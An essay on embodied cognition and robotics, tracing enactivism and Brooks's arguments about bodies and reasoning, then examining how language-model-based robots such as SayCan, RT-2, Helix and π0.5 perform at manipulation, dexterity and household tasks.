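In *The Embodied Mind* (1991), Varela, Thompson and Rosch argued that an organism and the world it deals with shape each other through the organism's activity. They called this view "enaction" and drew on Merleau-Ponty and on Buddhist meditation. They denied that cognition consists of recovering facts about an independent world.

Autonomy is hard to pin down, but *The Enactive Approach* (Di Paolo and Thompson, 2012) gives a procedure for identifying autonomous systems. An observer lists some processes and interferes with them one at a time. If stopping process A makes process B stop as well, the observer draws an arrow from A to B. Turning down a thermostat doesn't count, because it only changes the room temperature, but unplugging the heating does, because it stops the regulation altogether. The observer then looks for a network in which every process has an arrow from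 another member and an arrow to another member. The system is autonomous if each process would also run down without the network.

A living cell qualifies because its membrane keeps in the chemicals that its reactions need, and those reactions produce the material that repairs the membrane. When such a system also adjusts itself according to whether its prospects are improving or worsening, Di Paolo and Thompson call its behaviour sense-making. Their standard example is bacteria. Many swim towards food, but some species ignore a chemical they can't digest, even if it stimulates the same sensors. What attracts these species depends on what they can use to stay alive, as well as on what they detect.

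A robot vacuum cleaner that returns to its charger is not the kind of system Di Paolo and Thompson mean. Its motors need the battery, but its wheels and chips don't decay when the battery is flat, and someone can switch it on again a year later. Language models don't qualify either, for similar reasons. Di Paolo and Thompson doubt that an ordinary computer could ever do more than approximate such a system.

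The enactive view gives an attractive account of why anything is relevant to a creature. Sugar matters to a bacterium because the bacterium would otherwise die, and unlike Dennett's robots, it has no list of irrelevant facts to work through. But this explains relevance only where survival determines it, and a reader's survival doesn't depend on working out that a toy box fits in a playpen.

Dennett, a friendly critic, was unconvinced that psychology needed a revolution. In *Review of F. Varela, E. Thompson and E. Rosch, The Embodied Mind*, Dennett (1993) agreed that organisms help to make their environments, as living things did when they produced the air we breathe. But the air hardly changes during a hunt, so a scientist studying one can treat it as fixed. The book had praised Brooks's robots as an example of the new approach, but Dennett predicted that for anything beyond the simplest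 creatures "something awfully like representation is going to have to creep in". Brooks's own group had already built Toto, a robot with a map of landmarks.

### The argument from evolutionary time

Brooks's main argument for starting with bodies came from the history of life. By his dates, single cells appeared 3.5 billion years ago, fish 550 million years ago, humans in roughly their present form 2.5 million years ago, and writing less than 5,000 years ago. Since moving and sensing took most of that time to evolve, he reasoned that they must be the hard part. Language, expert knowledge and reason, he concluded, "are all rather simple once the essence of being and reacting are available".

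Brooks also considered that evolution may have sped up because it had arrived at symbols, in which case AI researchers could skip the slow part and start there. He answered, reasonably for the robots of 1990, that robots built around symbols performed worse than his own because their symbols didn't suit their sensors and motors.

The dates are weaker evidence than they seem. Almost 3 billion of the 3.5 billion years had passed before fish appeared, and much of that time went into the chemistry of cells, not seeing or walking. The time an ability took to evolve is also a poor measure of its difficulty. Eyes evolved independently dozens of times, but only one surviving species developed full language, which by itself would suggest that language is harder.

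The argument also runs together two claims:

- Reasoning is easier to build than perception and action. This is close to what people now call Moravec's paradox, after Hans Moravec, who observed that computers could play a decent game of checkers but lacked the physical skills of a one-year-old.
- Reasoning needs perception and movement as a basis. Brooks called these abilities "a necessary basis" for higher intellect.

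Moravec's paradox is that reasoning is easier to build into machines than perception and movement. If that is true, a machine might well acquire reasoning without those skills, so evidence for the paradox can count against Brooks's claim that they are the basis for reasoning.

### Reasoning without moving

In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. In 2026, models trained mainly on text and images have proved hard results in research mathematics. None of these models first learned to move through physical space. This is strong evidence that a machine can reason at a very high level without mobility and with no perception beyond still images and text.

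Language is a more surprising case than mathematics. Turing chose games and codebreaking for early research but set aside language learning because it seemed to depend "rather too much on sense organs and locomotion". Brooks had quoted this with approval, but in 2025 he acknowledged that language models had become proficient without the grounding in experience that everyone had expected them to need. He said this had bewildered most researchers, including him.

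People seem to use the brain areas that control their bodies when they think. Hearing the word "kick" activates parts of the brain that control the foot, and hearing "lick" activates parts that control the tongue. These findings are about how humans reason, and a machine may reason differently.

A defender of Brooks or Dreyfus could reply that the models learned from people who had bodies. *Beyond the Flesh* (Clark, 2005) had argued that embodied theories could explain advanced human thought only by taking seriously the structures people build to think with, such as written symbols. Language models were trained on an enormous stock of these. Perception and movement are therefore part of the history of machine reasoning, but Brooks had also wanted researchers to build a moving creature first, which turned out to be unnecessary. Training on computer-checked answers has also taken models that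 do mathematics beyond imitation.

### Robots that run on language models

Whether acting is harder than reasoning has to be tested on robots. Most recent robots use the same kind of network as chatbots, and Hoffmann and Patni describe how robotics adopted it in stages.

Robots first used language models for planning. In Google's SayCan (2022), a language model rated how useful each of the robot's skills would be for a request, a second network estimated how likely each was to succeed at that moment, and the robot chose the skill with the highest product of the two scores. For example, if somebody has spilled a drink and the sponge is in another room, "pick up the sponge" might score 0.6 for usefulness and 0.05 for success, giving 0.03 (these numbers are invented). "Find a sponge" might score 0.3 and 0.9, giving 0.27, so the robot looks for a sponge first. Other systems used a vision model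 to describe the camera image in words and another model to write code that controlled the arm. They updated the description at intervals and changed the plan if necessary. This was the same cycle of sensing, modelling, planning and acting that Shakey used, but with learned components instead of hand-written ones.

Passing everything between the parts as words lost too much detail, so engineers merged them into a single network called a vision-language-action model. It works roughly as follows:

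1. Developers start with a model that has learned from text and pictures on the web.
2. They train it further on recordings of robots at work, usually made while a person controlled the robot remotely.
3. In use, the model receives the latest camera images and an instruction such as "pick up the orange fruit".
4. It produces seven numbers: three for the movement of the gripper, three for its rotation and one for how far to open it.
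5. The robot moves, the cameras supply new images, and the cycle repeats.

In the earlier models, each of the seven numbers could take 256 values. If the gripper can move up to 5 centimetres either way in one step, each value covers about 0.4 millimetres. The model produces these values the same way it produces words, so what it learned from the web can affect what the robot does. For example, Google's RT-2 (2023) picked up a toy dinosaur when told to pick up the extinct animal.

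### Are these robots embodied?

Hoffmann and Patni, who work on robotics in Prague, argue that such robots are only "weakly embodied". Nearly everything happens in the large model, and the body is reduced to a gripper with a position, with hardly any account of the robot's joints, the forces on them or the give in its materials. The whole system runs in one loop. In many of the robots they discuss, from 2022 to 2024, that loop repeated only three to ten times a second, which is slower than a person has to react to catch a slipping glass.

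They don't think these systems are GOFAI. The representations come from data, not from a programmer, and the cameras help to keep them up to date. But they see three old problems:

- Grounding: a language model can discuss riding a bicycle without having what a robot would need in order to ride one.
- The body as an afterthought: the model's knowledge comes from human texts and pictures and takes no account of the particular robot.
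- Speed: the models have grown along with the computers, so thinking still holds up acting.

Hoffmann and Patni also object to learning from recordings. In a 1963 experiment by Richard Held and Alan Hein, one kitten walked around a small arena while another rode in a basket that the first one pulled. Both saw much the same things, but only the kitten that had walked was later able to place its paws correctly and avoid drops. Hoffmann and Patni compare the passenger to a robot that learns from recordings of a human driving it. They note that the robot has an advantage over the kitten because its recordings can include the motor commands, but it still can't try something else and see what happens.

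The hardest case for embodiment is a single model that controls many different bodies. The Open X-Embodiment project combined 60 collections of recordings from 22 kinds of robot, mostly arms, and found that training on several robots could improve performance on one. If bodies shape minds, recordings from other robots shouldn't help. Hoffmann and Patni answer that they help because the project ignored most of the differences between the bodies, leaving only the gripper's movements. Haugeland distrusted such a narrow boundary between mind and body, but the results show that a robot can do fairly well with one, at least on tasks such as picking things up and putting them down.

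Several of these criticisms apply more to the robots of their time than to the approach. In February 2025 the humanoid maker Figure introduced Helix, in which a large model processes the scene seven to nine times a second while a smaller network sends 200 commands a second. In January 2026 it added a third network for balance that runs 1,000 times a second. The arrangement resembles the layered robots of the 1990s, with a slow part that interprets the task above a fast part that controls movement. Robots have also begun to practise. In November 2025 Physical Intelligence, a San Francisco company, described a model that improved through its own attempts and human corrections. This more than doubled the rate at which it completed some of the hardest tasks, and one robot made espresso drinks for 13 hours.

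### Hands

Brooks thinks today's humanoids will fail because of their hands. In his 2025 essay he described two films from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, her fingertips are anaesthetised, and she drops matches, fumbles and takes about four times as long, although she can still see everything and feel the rest of her hand. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors that respond to light pressure, around 1,000 of them in each fingertip.

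By Brooks's account, Figure and Tesla were training their robots mainly on video of people doing chores, which records none of this. He accepted that learning from raw data had worked for speech, pictures and text. But in each case engineers had first put the data into a suitable form, often with methods people had developed long before to send sound, images or writing. Nobody has a comparable way to record touch and play it back. He called the idea that humanoids would soon take over human manual work "pure fantasy thinking" and predicted that even slightly dexterous ones were more than ten years from their first profitable use. (Brooks has a stake in this, since his own company makes wheeled warehouse robots.) Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Fortune* that investors were nonetheless putting billions of dollars into humanoids.

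In the essay, Brooks unexpectedly concedes a point to his old opponents. Current robots learn which action to take in response to what they sense at each moment. He now suspects that skilled use of the hands requires more than this, and that people often follow a plan for a task and use touch to adjust it as they go.

Figure argues that humanoids can learn directly from video of people because they see from the same height and move in similar ways. A reader of the essay made the more general point that sceptics had also said nothing could learn language without access to the things words refer to, and that language models had done so. Brooks replied to another reader that he had no objection to extra sensors, only to the belief that ordinary cameras were enough. In October 2025, a few weeks after the essay, Figure presented a new robot with fingertip sensors that can detect a weight of three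 grams. This suggests that the company agreed with Brooks about touch, though not about the timetable.

Physical Intelligence gave the most direct answer on dexterity. Brooks had cited an "Olympics" for robots devised by his colleague Benjie Holson, a list of fifteen tasks that any eight-year-old can do. In December 2025 the company trained its model on some of them. Its robots opened and went through a self-closing door, washed a greasy pan, turned a sock the right way out and, like Haugeland's robot, put a key in a lock. On average, they succeeded in about half of their attempts. They had simple two-fingered grippers and relied on cameras, so vision can take a robot further than Brooks's essay suggests. But the robot could not hang up a shirt with a sleeve inside out, another of the tasks, because its gripper was too wide for the sleeve, which no amount of training would have changed.

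### Unfamiliar homes

Shakey worked in specially painted rooms, and even Brooks's robots mostly stayed in one building. In April 2025 Physical Intelligence tested a model called π0.5 in three homes that were not in its training data. The robots, which had two arms and wheels, put dishes in the sink, tidied clothes and made beds, with some jobs lasting 10 to 15 minutes. The company had about 400 hours of recordings of such robots in around 100 homes. These made up less than 3% of the examples in the first stage of training, and the rest came from other robots and from the web. Before each movement, the model generated a short instruction such as "pick up the plate", which is at least a trace of explicit planning.

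The robot sometimes could not manage unfamiliar drawer handles, and some cupboards were physically too hard for it to open. It could also open and close the same drawer several times while putting things away. Tidying up requires some record of what has already been done, but the robot relied mainly on its current camera images, much as Allen relied on its latest sonar reading.

In January 2026 Figure showed a humanoid emptying and refilling a dishwasher in a kitchen for four minutes without help. Its hands could also pick out a single pill and push exactly 5 millilitres from a syringe. Longer chores remain difficult. At a 2025 contest with 50 household tasks in simulated homes, the winning program earned 26% of the available points. In October 2025 the company 1X began taking orders for a $20,000 home robot and offered to have a person control the robot remotely for chores it had not learned.

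Safety also limits what humanoids can do in a home. A robot twice as tall, with the same proportions, has eight times the mass, and its motors put a lot of energy into its legs to keep it upright. If it falls, its legs can hit somebody hard. Brooks advises people to stay three metres away from a full-size walking robot. According to the comment on behalf of Digit's maker, factories can keep robots and workers apart, and 24 months is a conservative estimate for a version that is safe to work beside.

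So machines were solving olympiad problems when they could use a front-door key only some of the time. That fits the claim that reasoning is easier to build than perception and action, but evolution may not be the reason. People had spent centuries writing down their reasoning, and by 2020 much of it was on the web, but nobody had recorded what their fingers felt. In November 2025 the company Generalist announced a model trained on 270,000 hours of recorded manipulation, several hundred times as much as the home recordings behind π0.5. If robots get better at manipulation with such data as quickly as language models improved with text, the lack of records will have contributed more to the long delay than the difficulty of movement did.
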